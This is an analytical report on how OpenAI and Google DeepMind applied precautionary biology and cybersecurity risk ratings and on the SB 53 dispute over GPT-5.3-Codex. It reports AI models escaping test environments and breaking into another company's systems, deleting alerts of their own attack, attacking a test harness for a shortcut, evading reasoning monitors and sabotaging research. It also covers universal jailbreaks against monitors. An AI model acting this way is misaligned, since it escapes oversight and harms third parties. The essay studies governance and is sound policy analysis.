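These points are good reasons to doubt that ChatGPT agent had reached High, though OpenAI had not claimed that it had. They also make it fair to call the headlines overstated, but they are weaker arguments against the precaution. The experts worked with the model for a few hours and the novices for about a day, while OpenAI's threat model involves months of persistence. OpenAI also regards its tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

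### From "treating" to "determined"

The precaution soon became routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* says that, "similarly to ChatGPT agent", the company decided to treat gpt-5-thinking, the GPT-5 family's reasoning model, as High in biology and chemistry. It repeats that OpenAI had no definitive evidence. ConductAtlas, a website that records changes to AI companies' documents, found that sentence still in place in September 2026.

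By July 2026, OpenAI was also applying the High label to cheap models. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it said it was "treating" all three models in the family as High, including Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient. It used the same word a month later in its *GPT-5.6 August Update*, a release that also gave free ChatGPT users a new default model.

Safeguards differed in strength even among models with the same label. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol, the family's flagship, refused 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models in the same test refused more than 90 percent. However, Sol answered 99 percent of the harmless prompts correctly.

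OpenAI's wording became inconsistent in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. In the summary of capability findings in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "determined" that Astra reaches High in biology and chemistry. But in the detailed biology section, it concluded that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High" and said further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. It based the conclusion on four tests, expert probing and earlier laboratory studies.

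| Test | OpenAI's cutoff | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted three of the four results as above the cutoff, but Astra's unadjusted scores passed only two. The tacit-knowledge result passed because OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer. This gives an upper bound on ability, and Astra refused that test's questions unusually often. OpenAI was also considering whether to retire the tests on tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols, because models may now score too high for either to be informative. Of the other two tests, Astra passed one and failed one. More than a year after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still had strong reasons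 for caution and no clear demonstration that a model had crossed the threshold. The detailed section fits that evidence better than the summary does, so GPT-6 Astra still belongs among the precautionary cases in biology. (In cybersecurity, OpenAI found that the same model had reached Critical.)

The summary in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, is as firm as the one for GPT-6 Astra. According to the passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI "determined" that both models in the release "meet" the High threshold in biology and chemistry. Read literally, this means OpenAI concluded that the models met the threshold and no longer treated them as High only as a precaution. But the word "determined" alone is weak evidence that the company had settled the question, because OpenAI also used it in the GPT-6 Astra summary while keeping the precaution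 in the detailed section.

The firmer wording does not reflect a jump in ability. Mowshowitz, who reviews each major system card on his blog, noted that scores on the High-level biology tests had slipped slightly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up. The most likely explanation is that the difference between treating a model as High and determining that it is High had stopped mattering inside OpenAI, since the model gets High safeguards either way.

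SecureBio, an outside evaluator, found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused to help evade DNA suppliers' screening when its separate filters were switched off. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". Its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines them as the minimum capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes. A model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its help with scientific protocols substantially increases the ability of a "low-resourced actor" to cause mass casualties, compared with using no generative AI.

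Below each critical level, Google sets an alert threshold on what it calls early warning evaluations. The gap allows for the time between rounds of testing, and it works only if it is wider than the progress models make in that time. Suppose a critical level corresponds to a score of 60 on some test and the alert is set at 50. If models gain about five points between rounds, a model that scores 51 sets off the alert, and its successor will probably still be below 60 when Google tests again. If models start gaining 15 points a round, a model that scores 49 sets off no alert, and its successor can pass 60 before anyone has had a warning.

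An alert leads to a response plan. In version 2.0 of the framework, in force in mid-2025, Google DeepMind expected most response plans to center on its listed mitigations against theft of the weights and misuse of the released model. It also allowed for stricter measures than the framework specified. Google thus fixes when it must respond but keeps some discretion over how.

Google ran its full set of tests on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released on August 1, 2025, because the model differed so much from earlier Gemini 2.5 models. The biology tests included multiple-choice knowledge questions, which are better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. Deep Think scored higher than the next best earlier model on every benchmark reported. Specialists who read its longer answers found them often more detailed and sometimes more accurate.

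Google DeepMind concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for weapons, but it needed more study to determine whether the model had reached the critical level. In the meantime, it took what it called a precautionary approach. It added measures to block dangerous answers, monitored use for serious misuse, restricted abusive accounts and tested the defenses against jailbreaks. It also wrote an internal safety case, a structured argument that these measures dealt with the risks it had identified. It did not need to raise its security, which already matched what the framework requires for a model at the critical level.

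In the same card, Google reported that Deep Think had set off the alert for cyberattacks, as Gemini 2.5 Pro already had, but had not reached the critical level. Google kept mitigations in place and tested more often. It reported both findings again for Gemini 3 Pro and, in 2026, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose model card ConductAtlas quotes. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published that April, still has the company identify critical levels, watch for models that reach them and prepare mitigations in advance.

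### A margin fixed in advance or chosen at launch

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Google each had a model that they could not rule out had reached their threshold for biological risk. Both companies turned on extra safeguards and called this precautionary, but they differed in how much they had decided beforehand.

A company that sets its margin early does so before it knows which product will trigger the alert or what a delay would cost. It also avoids the problem of accumulation that OpenAI described, because it measures every model against the same standard rather than the previous model. OpenAI had to notice the accumulation itself, when it had a product ready to ship.

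It is hard to know where to put the line, and Anthropic's sixfold buffer had already failed for that reason. Google has a related problem. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls the company's estimates of harm from these weapons "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. An alert set too high comes too late, while one set too low goes off for every new model and gives the company little information, as may have happened with Google's cyber alert. Google then has to judge each model on the rest of the evidence, much as OpenAI does.

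A company that uses judgment at launch can consider evidence that scores on its preset question sets would miss. SecureBio's virologists, for example, noticed that ChatGPT agent could handle background reading, experimental design and practical advice in a single request, which made the path to harm clearer than with earlier models.

A company that decides at launch how much extra caution to apply can also decide to apply none. OpenAI could have released ChatGPT agent with ordinary safeguards, citing the lack of definitive evidence, and nobody could have shown that it had broken a rule. If Google had ignored the Deep Think alert, however, it would have departed from its published framework, and critics could have pointed to the relevant passage.

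## GPT-5.3-Codex and the dispute under California's SB 53

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software over long tasks. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that threshold but could not rule it out. Within days, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of applying only some of the safeguards its framework sets for High models. Under SB 53, a new California law, omitting the others could be a legal violation.

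### The evidence for and against High

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It can do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI studied past incidents in which attackers caused severe harm in these ways. Each required the attackers to find advanced flaws, carry out an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. OpenAI chose a test for each of these skills and set "canary" thresholds, which are scores indicating that a model may be High. A High model should pass all three tests, but a model that passes them may still fall short of High.

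GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Its largest gain was on Cyber Range, a set of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks. It completed 12, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, completed eight. In one scenario, it worked out that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, reverse-engineered it and used what it learned to take control of the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed. In another, it found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left exposed and used it to delete the alerts its own attack had set off. After OpenAI closed that gap, the model failed the scenario.

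The other two tests showed little change. GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor on a set of professional hacking puzzles and scored 90 percent, up from 87, on CVE-Bench, which involves exploiting real flaws in web applications. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. The company uses CVE-Bench to measure consistency, so the three-point gain seems to have helped move the new model into a higher tier.

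Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, got less impressive results from a near-final version.

| Test | Run by | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Range, scenarios completed | OpenAI | 80% | 53% |
| CVE-Bench | OpenAI | 90% | 87% |
| Network attack tasks | Irregular | 86% | 68% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Irregular | 72% | 75% |
| Evading detection | Irregular | 53% | 52% |
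| CyScenarioBench, full scenarios completed | Irregular | None | Not reported |

CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack under realistic constraints. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reported that GPT-5.3-Codex often found a plausible way in, but could not keep its reasoning coherent from stage to stage or adapt when an assumption proved wrong. OpenAI had concluded almost the opposite from Cyber Range, where it saw the model make coherent progress through long operations.

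The tests probably explain the difference. OpenAI acknowledged that its simulated networks had less clutter than real ones and no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack. It also counted a scenario as completed if the model succeeded once in 16 attempts. Irregular ran older models with different supporting software, which also weakens its comparison with them.

Irregular's results are good evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could not reliably run a whole attack on a realistic target. They are weaker evidence about whether it could reach High the other way, by finding and exploiting flaws. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, used the model to find previously unknown bugs in open and closed software. OpenAI therefore had reasonable grounds to say it could not rule out High. Irregular described the label as "a conservative deployment posture".

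OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less cautious on launch day, when Fortune (2026) quoted him calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

### The safeguards against misuse

OpenAI trained the model to help fully with low-risk security work, to hold back some detail on high-risk techniques that both attackers and defenders use, and to refuse harmful actions such as stealing passwords. It also adapted the two-stage monitoring it had built for ChatGPT agent. On a deliberately hard set of examples, the second-stage reasoning model caught 89 percent of the answers it should have flagged, but only 24 percent of its flags were correct. OpenAI can send risky requests to a less capable model, and can warn, restrict or ban the account behind them.

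Because defenders need many of the same techniques as attackers, OpenAI launched the Trusted Access for Cyber program on the same day. Any logged-in user could use the model's advanced abilities, but people who often used the high-risk abilities had to verify their identity to keep access to them. The program covers work such as penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) and reverse-engineering malware.

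OpenAI had not yet released the model through its API, which other companies use to build models into their own products. For the API release, it planned to let those companies tag requests with an identifier for the user who made them, so that OpenAI could act against one abuser without cutting off a whole company.

The safeguards had known weaknesses at launch. In 1,375 hours of attacking the reasoning monitor on earlier models, testers found six complete universal jailbreaks and 14 partial ones. OpenAI decided that these did not need to delay the release and said it would fix them. The UK AI Security Institute developed its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It worked on 78 percent of a set of prohibited requests when allowed up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI responded that such jailbreaks are hard to find and that its account monitoring could still catch a user who succeeded.

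### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 succeeded a more ambitious bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 and then convened a working group on how to regulate frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The new law lets companies decide most of the substance. As Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* explains, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its frontier models, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Most of the law's requirements took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex five weeks later.

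Under SB 53, developers set their own thresholds and safeguards, and California can penalize them for breaking the rules they wrote. OpenAI wrote its framework in April 2025, before SB 53 became law, and some of the wording was loose.

### The Midas Project's complaint

The accusation came from the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported its argument, which has four steps:

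1. SB 53 obliges OpenAI to comply with its published framework.
2. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning behavior by the model itself that its developers did not intend, such as deceiving them or sabotaging their research.
3. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.3-Codex at High.
4. OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before release.

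The group concluded that OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore the law. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the lapse "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it when it needs to.

OpenAI's framework attaches four requirements to High in cybersecurity, and the complaint concerns only one of them.

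| Requirement | What OpenAI reported for GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|
| Security controls against theft | Layered protection of the model weights |
| Safeguards against misuse, for external release | Refusal training, monitoring, account enforcement, trusted access |
| Safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal use | Monitoring after the fact, which OpenAI considered inadequate for this purpose |
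| Contributions to cyberdefense | Free use of its security agent for some open-source projects, and work with outside testers |

OpenAI's own account supports the fourth step. The company had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, and took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to misbehave. But it reviewed the activity only afterward, and acknowledged that such review could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a Safeguards Report, the document in which OpenAI sets out whether its protections are sufficient.

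### Two readings of one table

The disputed requirement, a single entry in the framework's table of thresholds, calls for safeguards "against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". The neighboring column describes the risk that a model might get around OpenAI's sandboxing or monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.

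OpenAI wrote in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model had both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in substitute tests, that internal experts had confirmed this, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

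A reasonable argument supports OpenAI's reading. Under the framework, OpenAI first works out how a severe harm could happen and then chooses safeguards that would address it. The only misalignment risk described in the cybersecurity entry depends on long-range autonomy, so a model without that ability would not pose the risk the safeguard is meant to address.

The main problem for this reading is Appendix C.2, which the disputed entry cites. In it, OpenAI lists claims it can make to show that it has dealt with the risk from a misaligned model. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which it would support with evaluations showing that the model cannot act autonomously. A lack of autonomy is thus one way to satisfy the requirement, and OpenAI would have had little reason to list it if models without autonomy were exempt.

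Another table in the framework slightly supports OpenAI's position. Its entry for long-range autonomy proposes a misalignment report for models with High capabilities in any category, which suggests that OpenAI tied its concern about misalignment to autonomy from the start. But if that table already covers every High model with long-range autonomy, the separate cybersecurity entry adds little unless it applies more widely.

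The Midas Project has the better reading of the text. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, agreed, writing that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. On that reading, the requirement applied, and OpenAI had to document its case that the model lacked autonomy, including the limits of its evidence and the remaining risk. On OpenAI's reading, it could conclude that the model lacked autonomy and skip the report.

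### How good was the evidence on autonomy?

OpenAI conceded that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had to rely on substitutes such as TerminalBench. Irregular's results support OpenAI's conclusion, since a model that loses track of a multistage attack is unlikely to complete one unaided. CAISI's testers, however, saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis, although experts were involved.

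Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was much better at sabotaging AI research than its predecessor, scoring 0.88 out of 1 against 0.66. Apollo warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was of this kind. But the tasks were short, and Apollo had told the model to commit the sabotage. The model rarely acted deceptively without being told to.

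OpenAI also treated similar uncertainties differently. It applied misuse safeguards because it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate a cyberattack from start to finish, but it did not apply the same caution to long-range autonomy. Its definition of long-range autonomy gives a cyberattack without human direction as an example. Long-range autonomy also includes tricking people when an attack calls for it, so the two abilities are not identical. Still, a company that cannot rule out that a model could automate a cyberattack should find it hard to be confident that the model lacks long-range autonomy, even though OpenAI may have been right about GPT-5.3-Codex.

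### Had the threshold been met at all?

The third step of the complaint has a weakness beyond the dispute over wording. The framework's requirements apply to models that *reach* High, and OpenAI had said it did not know whether GPT-5.3-Codex did. Read literally, the framework did not yet require any of the High safeguards, so OpenAI could not have broken it by leaving one out.

If that defense succeeded, a developer could avoid every requirement of a tier by never making a determination. The framework offers some protection against this, because it lists only one ground on which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can clear a model, which is that the model scored below preset warning levels, called canary thresholds. GPT-5.3-Codex exceeded all three of its canary thresholds. The framework's list of the group's options is not exhaustive, so "treating" a model as High without a determination does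 not clearly break the rules. But OpenAI had much less room to release this model under ordinary safeguards than it had with ChatGPT agent. The misuse safeguards count as over-compliance only on a narrow reading of the framework.

OpenAI would also have struggled to make the literal argument that the High tier did not apply, because its public defense had presented the release as an application of that tier. The company had explained why its misuse safeguards were sufficient under the framework, and its chief executive had said that the model hit High.

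### The renewed complaint and California's lawsuit

In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The Midas Project revived its complaint in July, after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reported that one was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days. Johnston asked, "so where are the safeguards now", and argued that OpenAI could no longer rely on a lack of long-range autonomy.

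For the newer models, his argument is strong even on OpenAI's reading of the framework, but it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex, released five months earlier, had the same ability. Nolan also described the framework as a voluntary commitment, not a legal requirement. OpenAI does decide what the framework promises, but SB 53 requires the company to keep the promises it publishes.

California's next step was to open an investigation into the break-in in September, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. At the end of that month, the California Attorney General announced a formal demand for information in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued over the break-in on November 16.

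The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. But the state makes a related accusation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that its safeguards were adequate. The accusation focuses on experimental models OpenAI was testing, not on the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. The suit could establish how far a company must keep its safety promises without settling what the disputed table means.

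### Part of a tier or all of it

Under the "act as though" clause in its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to meet every requirement of the ASL-3 standard even when it applied the standard as a precaution. OpenAI's framework has no such clause, which leaves room for a developer to adopt the label but only some of the safeguards that come with it.

A developer can have good reasons to apply some safeguards and omit others. Misuse by customers and misbehavior by the model are different dangers, and a company may have strong evidence against one of them. Requiring every safeguard in every uncertain case would also make precaution more burdensome. But customers and regulators cannot tell from the risk label alone which protections are in place, and a developer has an incentive to leave out the ones that slow its own research. The best compromise would let a developer omit a safeguard if it published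 its reasons and evidence before release. OpenAI partly did this by disclosing the gap in the system card, but it offered a new interpretation of the requirement instead of the good evidence on autonomy that it needed.

Legal enforcement could discourage developers from using labels such as High at all. The Midas Project would have had a weaker case if OpenAI had added the same monitoring but said only that the evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex was inconclusive, so a cautious lawyer might advise against using the label. Avoiding it also carries risks, because SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about compliance, and a company that claimed to have ruled out High would have to defend that claim.

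OpenAI kept using the label after the complaint, including for GPT-5.6. This is only weak evidence that enforcement does not discourage developers from using the label, since the state had not penalized OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer worried about liability can also rewrite its framework so that the label brings fewer obligations, which is easier than withholding the label. OpenAI called its framework's wording ambiguous and said in the same note that future versions would make its own reading explicit.

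## GPT-6 Astra: from a possible to a confirmed Critical rating

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had rated no earlier model above High. It imposed stricter controls as a precaution, and on September 1 it concluded that Astra had reached Critical. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. By contrast, OpenAI had released ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex while it was still unsure how to rate them.

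### The Critical threshold

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, without human intervention, it can find zero-days (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) and develop working exploits "of all severity levels" in many "hardened", or well-protected, critical real-world systems. The second is that it can devise and carry out a complete, novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

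For a High model, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse only before release. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, because it could do serious damage from inside the company if a malicious insider misused it or it acted on its own. OpenAI's 2025 framework extends this requirement to models that the company forecasts will reach Critical.

That extension makes the August precaution less voluntary than the one for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's early results were strong enough to prompt a public warning, so it could hardly claim that it did not expect the model to reach the threshold, even though being unable to rule out a capability is not quite the same as forecasting it. The framework probably obliged OpenAI to add some controls, although it let the company choose which ones.

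### The provisional rating

OpenAI reached its provisional conclusion on the night of August 6, after several days of strong test results and expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It published no scores at that stage. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical and was still testing it. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution" (Constantin, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, 2026).

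OpenAI began moving work on its most capable models into isolated environments with restricted network and tool access. It strengthened the encryption and other protections around the model weights. Automated monitors read Astra's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, including in training and testing, and could trigger a security response to interrupt it. OpenAI also paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that a significant number of these workloads were still paused and that it was moving safety and alignment research to the new systems first.

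The provisional rating was also less disruptive than a final one might have been. If OpenAI had determined on August 7 that Astra was Critical, its framework would have required it to stop developing the model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Under the provisional rating, it could continue any work that met the new controls. When OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, it also announced that its safeguards were good enough for release, so the requirement to stop development never stopped all work on Astra.

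This exposes a weakness in the clause. A company that decides when to make a determination can delay it until its safeguards are ready. OpenAI had a good reason to wait, since it was still testing the model, but outsiders cannot tell when the evidence became sufficient. The company had also expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the document on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

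### What the July incident caused

The July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, caused some of the slowdown that summer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the break-in activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Press coverage tended to treat the two events as one. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, when the company had said only that it might. Fortune also quoted OpenAI's statement that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That statement is misleading about the two-week pause in training, though it may be true of the safeguards as a whole. OpenAI explained in September that it had paused training after the incident to secure its research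 systems.

| Measure | Cause |
|---|---|
| Immediate pause on research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | July incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, including some training of Astra | July incident |
| Hold on the largest planned reinforcement learning run, until August 28 | Both |
| Monitoring of all Astra's tool use, beyond training and tests | Provisional rating |
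| Pause on Astra work that did not meet the stricter controls | Provisional rating |
| Limited access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities at release | Critical capability |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. The large run that OpenAI held back was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted it four days before the Critical determination, once new safety and security requirements were in place. It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

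### The evidence for Critical

The results OpenAI published in September were much stronger than those for its previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Run by | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering programs, best of four attempts | OpenAI | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Breaking into software resembling parts of OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | Irregular | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
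| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once | Irregular | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. OpenAI warned that this score might be inflated, because Astra could have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but succeeded with another that it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days.

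The most direct evidence came from tests on widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They supervised the work for safety but could not offer ideas or direction. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra took less than 12 hours to find unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and use one to gain full control from an ordinary account. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers.

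Irregular's test results were more mixed. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. It also solved nine of the ten scenarios in CyScenarioBench, while GPT-5.3-Codex had completed none in February. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in the set of 226.

OpenAI based its determination on the first condition, which requires success against *many* hardened systems. Its own experts demonstrated such success on one browser and one operating system, while Irregular's results cover more kinds of software but less well-protected targets. The rating is reasonable, especially since Astra worked without expert guidance. A stricter reader could still conclude that OpenAI had shown Astra to be very close to Critical but had not quite proved it had reached that level, which would make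 the September determination itself somewhat cautious.

### Who could use what at release

Two days before the launch, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but let only a limited group of testers use its full cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI planned to extend access afterward through Daybreak Blue, part of the trusted-access program it had started with GPT-5.3-Codex. Organizations can apply for their teams, and individuals have to verify their identity and turn on stronger account security.

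The restriction removes most of Astra's ability to write exploits that prove a flaw is real, an ability that both defenders and attackers want. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests for such exploits with standard access and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. Even with Daybreak Blue, it fully completed only 3.5 percent of a broader set of advanced requests, because OpenAI still blocks work outside the program's defensive purpose.

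At release, OpenAI had to guard against malicious users and against harmful actions that Astra might take without anyone asking. To counter malicious users, it trained Astra to resist jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5 percent of adversarial cybersecurity requests in a test set, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, but the company's own searches found some new jailbreaks, which it then took steps to block.

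To guard against the second, OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of the model, accepting that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It also tested whether Astra would behave as the research model had in July, by giving models extremely hard tasks and planting a shortcut that required attacking the surrounding test system. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried the shortcut in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that one such test is weak evidence of how Astra would behave elsewhere.

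The monitoring has a weakness that also applies to the controls imposed in August. The monitoring depends partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra controls that reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra therefore depends heavily on the evidence that the model seldom tries to break rules.

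### Did the rating come too late?

On July 25, two weeks before the provisional rating, several critics argued that OpenAI had already built a Critical model. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Nolan that it looked "awfully like" the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack met the definition. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project agreed, noting that the models had worked on their own for a weekend and combined several zero-days. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. When OpenAI announced the rating for Astra, Constantin questioned whether it had acted in time, since OpenAI's test agents had escaped at least three times in three weeks.

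OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had reached Critical, and said that it was conducting a review. It came closer to answering them in its August 7 announcement, where it wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, and that Astra had played no part in the attack. But the announcement did not mention the research model that had done most of the damage and that most concerned the critics.

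OpenAI's later account of the incident supports much of their argument. The agents found previously unknown flaws in two companies' systems and combined them to gain administrator access, although no human had told the agents to attack either company. This resembles the second condition for a Critical rating, carrying out a novel attack when given a general goal.

There are also reasons for doubt. Johnston himself pointed out that the exploits might not have covered "all severity levels", although that phrase appears only in the first condition. The agents got into Hugging Face partly with login credentials left exposed on the internet, so it is debatable whether they defeated a hardened target. They also pooled their work through an improvised message board, which let them achieve far more than any one agent could have alone. But this is a weak reason for doubt, because OpenAI let Astra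 use dozens of helper agents in the tests that supported its Critical rating.

OpenAI gave Astra a provisional Critical rating because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The incident does not prove that the research model was Critical, but it is hard to see how OpenAI could have ruled this out after July 20, when it linked its agents to the break-in. By the standard OpenAI applied to Astra, the research model was due a provisional rating about two and a half weeks earlier. The delay probably made little practical difference, because OpenAI had already locked away the research model's weights and restricted similar work.

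The more damaging delay came before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders handling a related security problem in July did not grasp how significant this was. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* added that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

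OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, but it had not applied them to its own research. A provisional rating in June, with the controls that Astra received in August, might well have prevented the break-in.

### What 25 days of provisional status bought

OpenAI made the determination 25 days after the provisional rating. Waiting for certainty before adding controls would have been dangerous, because a developer that does so runs its riskiest tests without those controls. To find out whether Astra was Critical, OpenAI had to let it search for unknown flaws in real software for many hours, with helper agents and web access. The July break-in had happened during cybersecurity tests that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards.

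A model that might be Critical in cybersecurity could endanger the company's own network, and anything connected to it, even before release. In biology, by contrast, a developer can keep testing until just before release, because a model that might help a novice make a weapon poses little danger while it has no outside users, unless someone steals it.

Some of Astra's protection in those weeks predated the provisional rating, because OpenAI had already tightened its controls on training and testing after the July break-in. Under the rating, OpenAI also monitored every other use of Astra with tools, such as coding work by its staff, and applied stricter security to all work on the model. Without the rating, Astra would have been only partly protected for those 25 days. The rating would have mattered much more if the break-in had not happened.

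Starting early probably also brought the release forward. OpenAI launched Astra two days after the determination, and could do so only because it had been strengthening and testing the safeguards for weeks. If it had started on September 1 and needed the same 27 days that passed between the provisional rating and the launch, Astra would have come out on September 28. The delay might have been shorter, since some of the safeguards came from earlier models.

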